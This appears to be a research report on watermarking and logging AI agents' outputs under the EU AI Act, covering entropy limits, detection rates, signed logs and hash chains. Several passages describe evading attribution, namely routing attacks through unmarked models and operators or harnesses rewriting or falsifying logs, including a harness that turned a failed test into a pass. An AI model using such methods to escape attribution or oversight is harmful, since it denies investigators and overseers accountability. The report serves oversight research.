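How much of the mark a text carries also depends on how many of its words Claude chose. If Claude only corrects the grammar of a person's essay, only the corrections can carry the mark, and there may be too few of them for it to be detected. A translation carries the mark throughout, because Claude chooses every word. Copying a name and an amount from an invoice into a form is more like correcting grammar than translating, because the agent chooses few of the words.

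Six of the older models (Opus 3, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) come with a warning that they may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes the temperature, top_k or top_p. Top_k limits the draw to the k most likely tokens, and top_p limits it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With a top_k of 1, the model can pick only the most likely token, as at temperature zero.

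Anthropic gives no such warning for the other 13 models and does not explain why, although no distribution-preserving watermark can work at temperature zero. The newer models may not let developers change these settings, or the warning may cover only cases Anthropic considers common.

When Claude produces an image in a supported format, the software attaches a different kind of mark called a content credential. This is a cryptographically signed note in the file's metadata that records that Claude made or processed the image. It follows C2PA, an open standard that camera makers also use. The credential doesn't depend on the content having room for variation, so a plain white square can carry it as well as a detailed drawing. But it is easier to lose than a watermark, since converting the file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove it.

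### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act applies to providers, the companies or public bodies that develop an AI system and offer it in the EU under their own name. If the system generates or manipulates audio, images, video or text, the provider must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*), but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). National authorities handle most enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

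The EU AI Act requires a mark, but it doesn't have to be a watermark. The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), which contains its guidelines on Article 50, notes that the Act also lists metadata, cryptographic proofs of origin, logs and fingerprints as examples of marking techniques. As far as is technically feasible, the provider's chosen method must be effective, reliable, robust and able to work with other providers' systems.

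The Commission interprets feasibility as objective, so a provider cannot cite its own lack of resources as an excuse. But no provider has to use a technique that nobody has yet developed or brought to market, and the "state of the art" does not necessarily include experimental research. A provider could therefore probably keep its current watermark even though researchers have published designs that work better on predictable text.

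A voluntary Code of Practice sets out specific measures for meeting these requirements. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accepted it as adequate. A provider that signs can point to the Code's measures to show that it complies, while one that doesn't has to prove that its own approach is good enough. The European Commission (2026) reported about 190 signatories by the end of July. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the section for providers.

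According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), Google warned when it signed that further rules, while the technology was still developing, "could contradict Europe's goals for competitiveness and simplification".

### The 200-token threshold

Under the Code, providers must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Shorter free-form text is exempt, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Free-form text, which people can copy and paste without a file around it, cannot carry metadata, so the Code accepts a watermark alone. For images, audio, video and text inside a file, the Code normally requires both a watermark and signed, time-stamped metadata.

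The final Code makes internal logs and fingerprints optional, whereas the first draft required them "where necessary". PPC Land reported that the drafters also removed an option to use a provenance certificate instead of a text watermark. For ordinary text, signatories therefore have to rely on watermarking, the only one of these techniques that needs entropy.

The threshold reflects technical limits. The Code's drafters acknowledge that detection may be less reliable for passages just over 200 tokens than for longer ones, and they expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. The AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI, will review the Code at least every two years, according to the Commission's question-and-answer page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

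A token count is simple to apply but only roughly measures the room for a watermark. Under the basic limit, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% can catch at most 18% of 200-token texts if the model is 99.9% certain of each token. The same detector could in principle catch every 30-token message that contains ten independent, even choices. For ordinary prose, 200 tokens is still a sensible starting point, since OpenAI's detector caught most watermarked psychology passages of that length.

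Most single tool calls are far below the threshold. The payment call has about 50 tokens, so a signatory would not have to watermark it even if the Code treated it as free-form text.

### Which outputs the guidelines exclude

The Code explains how to mark an output, and the Commission's guidelines explain which outputs need a mark. The Commission approved the guidelines' content on 20 July 2026. It planned to adopt them formally once they were translated, and they would apply only from then on, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The translations are now available, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a page last updated on 5 November, describes the guidelines as adopted. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's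 Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Paragraph numbers here refer to the July text.

Under paragraph 63, an agent's action falls under Article 50(2) if it results in AI-generated audio, images, video or text that people can perceive. The European Commission contrasts this with web requests and browser actions, which people aren't meant to perceive directly, and with intermediate steps such as a model's reasoning before it answers.

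Under this test, a provider may have to mark only part of a tool call. When an agent sends a customer a long email, the call contains the name of the email tool, the customer's address and the body of the message. The provider has to mark the body because the customer will read it, but not the rest, which is an instruction to a program.

Paragraph 68 also lists outputs that fall outside the duty, and other paragraphs exclude a few more. The table compares the Commission's reasons for excluding them with what is known about how much room they have for a watermark.

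| Excluded output | Commission's ground or description | Room for a watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Short sequences of letters, numbers or symbols | Examples include single words, captions and interface labels | Almost none in one word, a little in a caption |
| Source code, database queries and configuration files | A computer interprets or executes them | Some, mainly in long programs |
| Comments in source code | They may form an integral part of the code | Often plenty |
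| Messages exchanged only between machines | No person is exposed to them | None in a status code, plenty in a long message between agents |
| Intermediate reasoning | It is a processing step | Usually plenty |
| Web requests and browser actions | People are not meant to perceive them directly | Very little |
| Data that a system extracts and structures without summarising | The system creates nothing new | Very little |
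| Translations | They count as standard editing or minor alteration | Plenty |

If only another program reads an AI reviewer's verdict, two exclusions apply, because the verdict is a single word and a message between machines. If the software shows the payment call to the account holder for approval, or the recipient reads its note on a bank statement, the call is no longer a message that only machines see. But the note "Payment for invoice 88" would probably still count as a short sequence, so the provider would not have to mark it.

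The guidelines also exempt some business uses if they meet all of the following conditions. The output must be strictly technical, such as an engineering design or a maintenance instruction. It must be intended only for a limited, predefined group of professionals within the provider's and deployer's organisations, and not for use outside the company. There must also be safeguards against foreseeable misuse. An agent that writes detailed instructions for a factory's maintenance staff could meet these conditions. Its provider wouldn't have to mark the instructions, even if they ran to several pages and could easily carry a mark.

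### Legal purpose and technical limits

Paragraph 67 gives the main reason for these exclusions. The duty exists so that people can tell AI-generated content from other content, which should reduce deception and manipulation and protect trust in information. The duty does not target content unrelated to that aim, which people cannot perceive or are not meant to interpret, verify or act on. The list in paragraph 68 follows directly from this reasoning. The Commission's formal reason for excluding source code is therefore the law's purpose, although code is also hard to watermark.

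The reason fits captions and interface labels less well, because people do read them and act on them. The Commission gives no separate reason for excluding short outputs. It may reasonably have thought that single words pose little risk of deception, or that no one could mark them reliably.

Other provisions are based more openly on technical limits, including the Code's 200-token threshold, the general condition that marking be technically feasible, and an exemption for content that a system generates live and no one records, as in some video games. Under that exemption, the provider can skip the mark only if marking is not feasible and the players know that the content comes from an AI system. Cost can also be a factor. For a navigation system built into a car, simple metadata may be enough if the output cannot leave the car.

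An output's exemption from marking under European law is therefore weak evidence that it cannot carry a mark. Translations are the clearest case. The Commission lists them among the minor alterations that need no mark, yet Anthropic says that Claude's translations carry one. The company also says that comments in code can carry the mark, although the Commission's guidelines may exempt them along with the code. A model's reasoning is often thousands of words of ordinary language, and messages between agents may be as long. Anthropic's watermark applies to all text that a supported model generates, so it may already be in both.

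A watermark can be hard to detect even when the law requires it. A worked solution to a mathematics problem can easily exceed 200 tokens, the length above which a signatory must watermark it. But OpenAI found its own watermark substantially harder to detect in mathematics than in more flexible prose.

The law is of limited use after an incident because its purpose is to protect people who may mistake what they read, watch or hear for human work. If an agent breaks into a server by sending web requests, nobody is deceived about who wrote them, but the victim needs to know where they came from. The Act covers records of what high-risk systems do under a separate logging duty.

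A compulsory mark must show that content is artificial but need not identify who created it, as the European Commission stresses in paragraph 94. The Commission also advises that, because of data protection law, detectors should not process information about the creator. A provider that wanted its text watermark to identify the customer, as some researchers have proposed, would have to reconcile the design with this advice. Anthropic's mark contains no information about users, so it avoids this problem but cannot help to find the person or agent responsible.

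### Who may use the detectors

Claude's detector is in private preview. Anthropic offers it to eligible regulators, law enforcement agencies, media organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and to selected companies that need to check marks on their own Claude outputs to comply with the Act. A company that finds a suspicious script on its server does not obviously belong to either group, and might have to ask the police or a researcher to run the test. By contrast, anyone can check a file's content credential with a free tool.

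These restrictions follow from a compromise in the Code. Providers must offer detection free of charge, but those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for unusually heavy use if detection is expensive for them. Regulators, law enforcement, media, researchers and civil society groups always get free, unlimited access. Because detection is less reliable in free-form text, providers may restrict it to verified experts, PPC Land reports. The guidelines aim more broadly to make the means of detection available to anyone who might be exposed to the content.

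Two of the Code's rules would matter in an investigation. Providers must delete any text submitted for detection as soon as the test is over, so a victim can submit a confidential script without leaving a copy with the provider. On request, they must also supply a digitally signed result with the time, an identifier of the detector and a hash of the text. Because any change to the text would change the hash, a court could use it to confirm that the provider tested the script now in evidence. The signature would prove what the detector reported, but the detector could still be wrong.

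For now, an investigator who doesn't know which company's model wrote a text may have to try several detectors, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If ten detectors each have a false positive rate of 1% and err independently, an unmarked text has almost a 10% chance of setting off at least one. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. Freshfields describes several ways to do this, including a common interface that forwards each query to the right detector and a detector shared by a group of providers. A common interface would be convenient, but it would not remove the added risk of false alarms unless the providers adjusted their thresholds.

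### Detection rates nobody can yet compare

Anthropic's explanation of its watermark gives no detection rates, only general remarks about the length and type of text. OpenAI's results allow a comparison between psychology and mathematics, but both subjects differ greatly from the outputs at issue here. Google's large test of Gemini compared user ratings and showed that the watermark did not bother readers. It did not measure how well a detector would find the watermark in Gemini's answers. The best figures for code come from tests of researchers' own watermarks on open models, often at a false positive rate of about 5%.

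For an investigator, the most useful figures would show how often a working detector finds its mark in each kind of output:

- programs with and without comments
- database queries, configuration files and shell commands
- tool calls, both singly and over a whole session
- verdicts and other answers of a few words

The researchers would also have to report length and sampling settings, since either could explain a difference between two kinds of output. They would need to repeat the test after a formatter has tidied the code or a harness has put a call's fields into a standard order. If a detector gives no result for short texts, they should report how often this happens alongside the detection rate.

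Independent researchers may now be able to run such a study, because the Code gives them free access without volume limits. They could generate several thousand outputs of each kind with a model and submit them to its provider's detector. To measure false positives, they would also need outputs that certainly contain no mark, such as code that programmers wrote before text watermarks existed.

The second part of the test requires many unmarked texts. If a detector flags none of 3,000 independent unmarked texts, the researchers can be about 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 0.1%. To show a rate below one in a million, they would need three million texts. Common commands need particular attention because a detector with a fixed key always gives the same result for the same command. If a widely used command scores high, the detector could falsely flag thousands of users, and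 testing a sample of unusual programs would not reveal the problem.

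## Which agent actions can carry a mark

An agent's action can carry a useful mark if the model has enough harmless choices and an investigator can later see what it chose. A command to delete a folder leaves almost no choices. When an agent clicks a button on a website, the model may have described the click in many words, but the website receives none of them.

The table sorts common outputs on this basis. "Markable" means one output of ordinary length has enough harmless alternatives to carry a mark. "Only in bulk" means a single output has some harmless alternatives but too few, so an investigator would need many outputs from one source. "Not markable" means the only real alternatives are mistakes or different decisions. These classifications are judgements based on the detection bound and the experiments on code, because few researchers have tested these outputs directly.

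| Output | Free choices available | Do the words survive? | What breaks if a mark steers the choice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command | A few equivalent options | Often, in a command history or the harness's log | The command fails or acts on the wrong file | Only in bulk |
| File deletion | Almost none | Often not, since only the file's absence remains | The wrong file disappears | Not markable |
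| API call with fixed arguments | Order of fields at most | The values do, their layout often does not | The call fails or does something else | Not markable |
| Payment | Wording of the note | Recipient, amount and usually the note | Money goes astray | Only in bulk, through the notes |
| Permission change | None | The new permission does | The wrong person gains access | Not markable |
| Yes-or-no approval | One of two answers | Yes | The decision itself | Not markable |
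| Classification label | One of a few labels | Yes | The classification itself | Not markable |
| Numerical score | The last digit | Yes, unless software rounds it | Decisions close to a threshold | Only in bulk |
| Database query | Aliases, order of conditions | Only if the database logs full queries | The query returns or changes the wrong rows | Only in bulk |
| Configuration edit | Comments, order of settings | Usually, until a program rewrites the file | A service stops or becomes insecure | Only in bulk |
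| Short patch | Some names and equivalent expressions | Yes, until someone reformats the code | The program gets a new bug | Only in bulk |
| Long program | Names, comments, structure | Mostly | Bugs, if the mark touches predictable tokens | Markable |
| Commit message | Wording of a line or two | Yes, in the project's history | The message misdescribes the change | Only in bulk, unless it is long |
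| Email | Wording | Yes | Dates, names and amounts | Markable if it runs to several paragraphs |
| Report | Wording and order | Yes, though readers may copy only parts | Figures and dates | Markable |

Length matters as much as the type of output. A 200-line shell script should be classed with long programs, while a two-line email has no more room for a mark than a commit message. These classifications differ from the European exemptions, which cover both long programs and one-word answers.

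Scores are a borderline case. A reviewer that rates an action's risk from 0 to 100 could often write 71 or 72 without consequence. But if the harness blocks everything above 71, a mark in the last digit determines whether the action goes ahead.

### What steering breaks

A wrong tool call can do irreversible damage, such as transferring money or deleting data. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's uncertainty can show which of its calls are wrong, in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026). They gave eight open models requests that required one or more calls. The best simple measure was how low a probability the model assigned to its own most likely call. On a mixture of four kinds of task, this measure separated wrong calls from correct ones with an average AUROC of 0.76, where 0.5 is chance.

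Some of the entropy in a tool call reflects the model's uncertainty about which call is correct. The rest comes from harmless choices of form, such as spacing or the order of arguments. A detector can't easily separate the two. With a distribution-preserving watermark, the model would make wrong calls about as often as it does without one, but a watermark that favors tokens on a "green" list could raise that rate when the wrong call's tokens are on the list.

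Wang and colleagues object that watermarking also corrupts the strict syntax of tool calls. A filter that enforces the schema can prevent this, but it would not stop the watermark from changing a €250 payment to €520, since both amounts fit the schema.

Watermarking may be especially likely to introduce errors in values like these. In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models questions along with documents that contained the answers, and compared the models' answers with and without a watermark. Accuracy fell under all six watermarks they tested, including the list method, SWEET, Aaronson's rule and a version of SynthID. Under the list method, it fell most for numbers and dates.

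The researchers describe two ways a mark can cause factual errors. It can directly favour a wrong token, or it can change an earlier word harmlessly but cause an error later. In their example, the mark leads the model to write "session" instead of "meeting". This change weakens the model's attention to the date in the document, May 12, and it writes May 21. To isolate the second effect, the researchers switched the mark off whenever the next token was a fact. The model's attention to the relevant passage still fell as the mark in the preceding text became easier to detect.

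This result is harder to explain for distribution-preserving marks. An unmarked model also writes "session" some of the time, and averaged over all keys, a marked model should make the same mistakes as often. The loss may come from testing particular keys or from repeated contexts, which weaken the guarantee. The loss is still a reason to test a mark on an agent's actual work before relying on the mathematics.

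Ye, Hu and colleagues' remedy leaves names, dates, numbers and other facts from the source unmarked, and strengthens the model's attention to the passages that contain them. At a setting where the detector caught 90% of marked texts with a false positive rate of 1%, this removed about 90% of the loss in accuracy. A report has plenty of other words that can carry the mark. In the payment call for invoice 88, the remedy would exempt the recipient, the amount, the currency and the invoice number, so only a few words of the note could carry it.

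### What researchers have measured in real tool calls

No one appears to have published the total number of bits in a real tool call. Several measurements come close, and most suggest the number is small.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on output length, from about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their own work. In a typical step, the model read more than 100,000 tokens, but the median output was only 252 tokens for Claude Code and 184 for Codex. These counts include the model's reasoning, so the tool calls themselves were shorter. Codex also produced many outputs of about 40 tokens, because it often called a tool that waits for an earlier command or interrupts it.

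In the same data, a behavioural watermark that influenced only the choice of tool would have at most about one bit per call to work with. Among some 253,000 Codex calls with complete timings, about 73% ran a command, 24% used the waiting tool, and two other tools made up nearly all the rest. This distribution has an entropy of about one bit per call, and knowing the context can only lower the average. Most of an agent's freedom is in what the command does, which is also where a wrong choice causes damage.

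The context may determine an agent's choice of tool early in a step. *SPORK* (2026) describes a test in which the open model Qwen3-32B had to name a tool near the start of a step. Across five benchmarks, its answer predicted the tool it later called.

Work on faster text generation gives indirect evidence about how much a mark can influence the tokens inside a tool call. *Stateful Inference for Low-Latency Multi-Agent Tool Calling* (2026) uses a program that guesses the next tokens by finding matching text earlier in the session. The model accepted nearly 100% of the guesses in the structured parts of tool calls, but sometimes fewer than 10% in prose. A mark can have very little influence on tokens that a program can predict by copying earlier text.

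*SimpleTool* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2026) sorts a call's tokens by how predictable they should be: brackets and commas have almost no entropy, field names have little, and values have a lot. The paper offers this as an intuition, not a measurement. The claim about values is doubtful for watermarking, because a value the model has to work out can still have only one right answer, such as the amount of a payment once the model has read the invoice.

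Other studies measured entropy directly, but not per call. The peak that Meng and colleagues found at the start of each action was less clear in agents that search the web. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) reports a sharp rise in entropy in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call, and more uncertainty after search results than after the output of a Python program. Entropy also varies with the harness, the software around the model. *AlphaDiana* (2026) compared the average entropy of trajectories with different numbers of tool calls. Entropy fell after the first call under the OpenClaw harness, but under OpenCode it peaked at about four calls in trajectories that ended in a wrong answer. An entropy figure from one agent may therefore not apply to another that uses the same model.

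Someone with access to a model's probabilities could measure the room for a mark fairly easily. The detection bound equals the average of

min(1, α / Q(y))

over the calls y that the model writes, where Q(y) is the probability of the whole call and α is the false positive rate. A researcher could take a recorded context, sample a few hundred calls, calculate this value for each and average the results. Counting how often each call appears would not be enough. The ten samples per request that Ye, Aichberger and colleagues drew can show at most 3.3 bits that way, even if the model has thousands of options. Models that reason before they act add a difficulty, because Q(y) then has to average over all the reasoning that could have led to the call.

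### An invented coding session

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a program that misreads dates, and the agent takes ten steps. This is a fairly short session. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median session had 25 tool calls, and a few very long sessions raised the average to 101.

All numbers in the next table are illustrative. The second column gives the assumed choices at each step, the third gives them in bits, and the last shows the result of applying the detection bound to that step alone at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

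| Step | Assumed choices | Bits | Highest possible detection power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the failing test | Four forms: 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.24 | 0.4% |
| 2. Search for the date function | 8 equally likely commands | 3 | 0.8% |
| 3. Open the file | Two forms: 99%, 1% | 0.08 | 0.2% |
| 4. Change three lines | 64 equally likely patches | 6 | 6.4% |
| 5. Run the test again | Two forms: 99%, 1% | 0.08 | 0.2% |
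| 6. Write a new test | 4,096 equally likely versions | 12 | 100% |
| 7. Run all tests | Two forms: 99%, 1% | 0.08 | 0.2% |
| 8. Delete a temporary folder | Two forms: 90%, 10% | 0.47 | 0.2% |
| 9. Save the change with a message | 256 equally likely messages | 8 | 25.6% |
| 10. Upload the change | One form | 0 | 0.1% |

If the choices are independent, the session contains about 30 bits. Even its most likely version has a probability of less than one in 600 million, so the bound allows the session as a whole to be detected with certainty. But 26 of the 30 bits are in the patch, the new test and the message.

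The other seven steps are commands, which together contain only about four bits. An investigator with only those commands could detect the mark at most 7% of the time, or at most 67% with the patch as well. The deletion, the step most likely to interest an investigator, would on its own allow detection at most 0.2% of the time.

Existing methods would do much worse than the bound. Suppose 29 of the bits came from 29 separate, even choices between two tokens, and the detector could ignore every other token. With the list method at δ = 2, about 20 of the 29 tokens would be green on average. The detector would need at least 24 green tokens to keep the false positive rate below 0.1%, so it would catch only about 8% of marked sessions.

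The choices are also unlikely to be fully independent. The message largely follows from the patch, so eight bits may be an overestimate. A formatter could make many of the 64 patches identical. But a session of several hundred steps that produced a few thousand lines of code would have more than enough bits for a mark.

### Marked text that comes loose from the action

Agents write a lot of text that isn't part of any action, such as reasoning, progress messages and comments. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) measured how two families of open models, Gemma and Qwen, divide their output. With reasoning on, it made up 46% to 68% of Gemma's tokens, depending on the task, and 29% to 41% of Qwen's. With reasoning off, tool calls made up 88% to 98% of Gemma's output and 70% to 82% of Qwen's.

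Reasoning can easily carry a mark. According to *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), about half of the tokens in a model's reasoning have almost no entropy, but a fifth have roughly one bit or more. At that rate, 250 tokens of reasoning contain at least 48 bits of entropy, which is more than the whole invented coding session contains.

The mark does not tie the reasoning to the command that follows. Someone with access to the log can replace the command and keep the marked reasoning, and the detector will still find the mark. Deleting the reasoning and keeping the command can hide the agent's involvement. The same applies to a marked comment above a line of code, or to a marked email that accompanies a payment. In each case the mark is evidence about who wrote the text, and an investigator needs other evidence to connect the text to the action.

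Often the investigator won't have the reasoning in readable form. Claude Code and Codex both save a log of each session by default, but Zhu and colleagues report that the reasoning in these logs is encrypted.

### Actions that arrive without the model's words

When an agent orders a product on a website, the model might write an instruction to click at a point on the screen. The harness carries out the click, and the browser sends the shop a request containing the product number and the customer's account details, as it would if a person had clicked. The shop never receives the model's tokens, so it can't test them for a mark.

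An and colleagues argue that a text watermark mostly affects how the model words a call and has little influence on which action it takes. They add that most of the wording, and the watermark signal in it, disappears before anyone outside can see it. These are their main reasons for marking the choice of actions instead.

How much of the agent's generated text survives depends on the action and on where the investigator looks. An email arrives with its full text, and a program stays in the project. Deleting a file leaves no text in the folder, though the command may survive in a log on the machine where the agent ran. The logs of Claude Code and Codex contain the original arguments of each tool call and the time of each event. An investigator who can examine that machine is therefore much better placed to recover the text than the owner of a server the agent acted on.

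Customers of agent platforms often see less. An and colleagues write that 82.8% of 29 commercial platforms expose only the final actions and conceal the reasoning and intermediate tokens. The figure comes from Wang and colleagues' paper on AgentWM, whose appendix sorts the platforms by what they show by default:

- **Full record:** Three platforms (LangGraph, Langfuse and PydanticAI) show the model's complete inputs, outputs and reasoning.
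- **Actions:** Twenty-four, including Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce and n8n, show the sequence of actions and a summary of the reasoning.
- **Results only:** Two, Devin and Workday Illuminate, show little beyond the final output.

Members of the survey's middle group also show summarised reasoning, so the group is slightly more open than An and colleagues' description suggests. But a summary doesn't help a detector, because it replaces the words that carried the mark. Wang and colleagues add that platforms often summarise or filter the details of tool calls, or provide them inconsistently. An investigator might learn that an agent called a payment tool but not see the note it wrote.

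The exact percentage may be unreliable, because Wang and colleagues sorted the products themselves to support the assumptions behind their own watermark. Their text says that Manus hides its internal workings completely, but their table puts it in the middle group. The default settings also don't limit everyone equally. A company can run some of these products, such as n8n, on its own computers and record more, and a platform's operator may keep records that customers never see.

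### Fields that can hold an explicit tag

Some fields in a tool call can hold any unique value. Many services, for example, use a request identifier to avoid processing the same payment twice. The harness can fill such a field with a cryptographic tag, which works much better than a statistical watermark.

The usual tool is a message authentication code, a short string that a program calculates from a message and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right string for a new message. For the payment of invoice 88, the process might be:

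1. The harness takes the completed call, including the recipient, the amount and the time.
2. It calculates the code from this information and the secret key.
3. It writes the code into the request identifier and sends the call.
4. Later, someone with the key repeats the calculation on the recorded call and checks that the result matches the identifier.

A common format for such identifiers has room for 122 random bits, so an unrelated identifier would match by chance about once in 5 × 10^36 cases. Even a 40-bit tag would do so only about once in a trillion. The check works on a single action and doesn't require an estimate of the model's probabilities.

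Such a tag doesn't violate the detection bound, because an identifier that would otherwise be random already has entropy, and each possible value is extremely improbable. The recipient and amount still leave the agent no choice, but the tag depends on them. If someone later changes €250 to €2,500 in the record, the tag no longer matches, whereas a statistical mark in the note would survive the change.

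A yes-or-no approval can also carry a tag if the message that delivers it includes an identifier. The harness can tag the whole message, although the word "safe" itself cannot carry a mark. A file deletion can be tagged in the same way if it goes through a service with request identifiers, but not if it is a bare command on a local machine.

The tag only helps if the receiving service keeps the identifier, and some services replace it with their own. An attacker who copies an entire request also copies its valid tag, so the service has to reject identifiers it has already seen. Anyone who can check a tag with the secret key can also make one, which is a problem if the operator and the investigator don't trust each other.

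A valid tag shows that software with the key sent the request, but it doesn't show that a particular model wrote the command. The harness would add the same tag if a person or another company's model had written it.

### Models that run without a mark

A statistical watermark depends on whoever runs the model. With an open model, that person controls the software that draws each token and can leave the watermark out. The developer could train the pattern into the model instead, but a user who trains the model further may weaken the pattern. An and colleagues point out that most companies that build agents can't use this approach, because they rent closed models and can't change them.

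An attacker can avoid a mark and still use the stronger commercial models. A marked model could plan the attack, and a small unmarked model could turn the plan into commands. The commands would then contain only the second model's choices of wording.

A negative test is therefore weak evidence, especially for a single action. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a person or a marked agent issued a command. If the detector catches 0.4% of marked commands and wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked ones, a negative result lowers the probability of the marked agent from 50% to 49.9%. A negative result from a perfect detector would rule out the marked agent, but it would not show whether the command came from a person or from one of the many unmarked agents.

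Actions in deliberate attacks are the least likely to carry a mark, since attackers have the most reason to choose an unmarked model. A mark is more likely to be present when a company's own agent makes a mistake.

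## Signed logs and receipts for agent actions

If an agent that looks after a server issues the command "reboot", that single fixed word can't carry a watermark, but the harness can attach a digital signature to it. A digital signature is a short string that a program calculates from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to exactly that message, but only someone with the private key can produce it. This is an advantage over a message authentication code, which uses the same key for producing and checking.

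The signature is stored next to the command, in a log or a separate field, and leaves the command unchanged. Signing therefore works however predictable the command was, even if the model ran at temperature zero. In Ed25519, a common scheme, a signature takes up 64 bytes, and nobody can feasibly forge one without the private key.

The harness should sign a record that contains the command, the machine, the agent, the time and a unique number. If it signed only the word "reboot", someone could reuse the signature wherever else that word appears. When a reviewer answers "safe", the record also has to identify the action under review. Otherwise an attacker could move a valid approval from a harmless action to a harmful one.

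A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed this record. It does not show that the record is true.

### A chain of three entries

Signatures on separate entries don't reveal that someone has deleted one. A hash chain does, at least between the first and last entries. It uses a cryptographic hash function, whose outputs serve as fingerprints because nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share one. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the usual formula:

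h_i = SHA-256(h_{i−1} || e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th entry in a fixed format, h_{i−1} is the fingerprint of the entry before it, || joins the two, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The fingerprints below are invented and have four characters instead of the usual 64.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11, opened invoice 88 | 0000 | a41c |
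| 2 | 10:02:14, paid €2,500 to NL-4471 | a41c | 7be0 |
| 3 | 10:02:15, emailed the account holder | 7be0 | 19d5 |

The harness signs each entry's own fingerprint. Suppose the invoice was for €250, and someone hides the overpayment by changing the amount in entry 2. An auditor who recalculates that entry's fingerprint gets c302 instead of 7be0, while entry 3 still refers to 7be0. Deleting entry 2 would also be detectable, because entry 3 would refer to a missing entry.

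The forger could recalculate the fingerprints of entries 2 and 3 but would need the private key to sign them, which stops an intruder who doesn't have it. The operator has the key and can write a whole new chain that passes every test.

An outside party can prevent this by holding a checkpoint, a copy of the latest fingerprint. If the operator sends 19d5 to an auditor at 10:03 and later rewrites the chain, the new chain will end in a different fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents from a separate machine, acknowledges that only such an outside copy can expose a rewrite by someone with full access to the database. The outside party doesn't need to see the entries.

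A transparency service keeps such evidence for many operators. It adds fingerprints to a public log that only grows, and gives each operator proof that the log includes its entry. *Agent Record* (2026), a proposed internet standard, also provides for independent witnesses, who check that each new version of the log is consistent with the last and countersign it.

A checkpoint protects only the entries that existed when the operator made it. If the operator deletes entry 3 before sending a checkpoint that covers it, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. In the system Shaw tested, up to several hundred of the newest entries at a time had no checkpoint.

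### Entries that never reached the log

A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and completeness if no action is missing from it. A log with integrity can still omit the only action that matters. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which anchors agents' logs on a blockchain, guarantees integrity but lists completeness as a non-goal. Product descriptions can be less careful. Microsoft's tutorial for its Agent Governance Toolkit calls for a "tamper-proof log", but its first example creates the log in the memory of the operator's own program, where the operator could alter it.

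A log can lose entries even when no one is dishonest. Shaw studied a program that approves or refuses an agent's tool calls and records each decision in a hash chain before it answers. In 70 runs with about 156,000 requests, Shaw crashed, froze or cut off parts of the system and compared the chain with the answers that clients had received. No answer was missing from the chain. Shaw then set the database to confirm entries before saving them to disk. Over five runs with a database crash, the chains lost seven decisions that clients had already received. Every chain still verified, and only the clients' own lists revealed the loss.

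The log also contained 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived too late to act on, after the two-second limit that the product's own client software uses. An "allowed" entry therefore doesn't prove that the action took place.

Recording first also takes time. On Shaw's laptop, one customer organisation could get about 58 decisions a second before delays became long, which is enough for one agent but could hold up a large team. By default, the product allows an action if it can't get a decision, and notes the gap. Operators who want to block unrecorded actions have to change that setting.

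### A test with 28 false records

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the harness writes a false log. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a harness for coding agents. They then made aider omit the model's reply from the log in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. A second log, kept by a separate process outside the harness, exposed all 28 falsehoods.

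The hash chain's failure was predictable, because the harness calculates the fingerprints from whatever it writes. The outside log's success is more informative, but this was its easiest test because the researchers knew in advance what was false. In a harder test, they fixed the rules for comparing the logs before collecting 84 new records. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records.

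It also found unplanned omissions. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects some of the model's replies, such as those with several tool calls, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of its 28 runs, and nothing in the logs showed that anything was missing.

The outside log records the messages between the harness and the model, as well as the programs run and file changes made on the machine. Dai and colleagues showed why it needs both by using a harness that also deceived the model. The harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the message log contained the same false result. The program log had the test's original exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded, and this exposed the false result in all 11 runs where the harness had a failure to hide.

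The method assumes the operator, who runs the outside log, is honest. If that is in doubt, the model provider's records can serve as a further check. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the outside log exactly. The tests covered only five harnesses, and no task ran longer than seven minutes.

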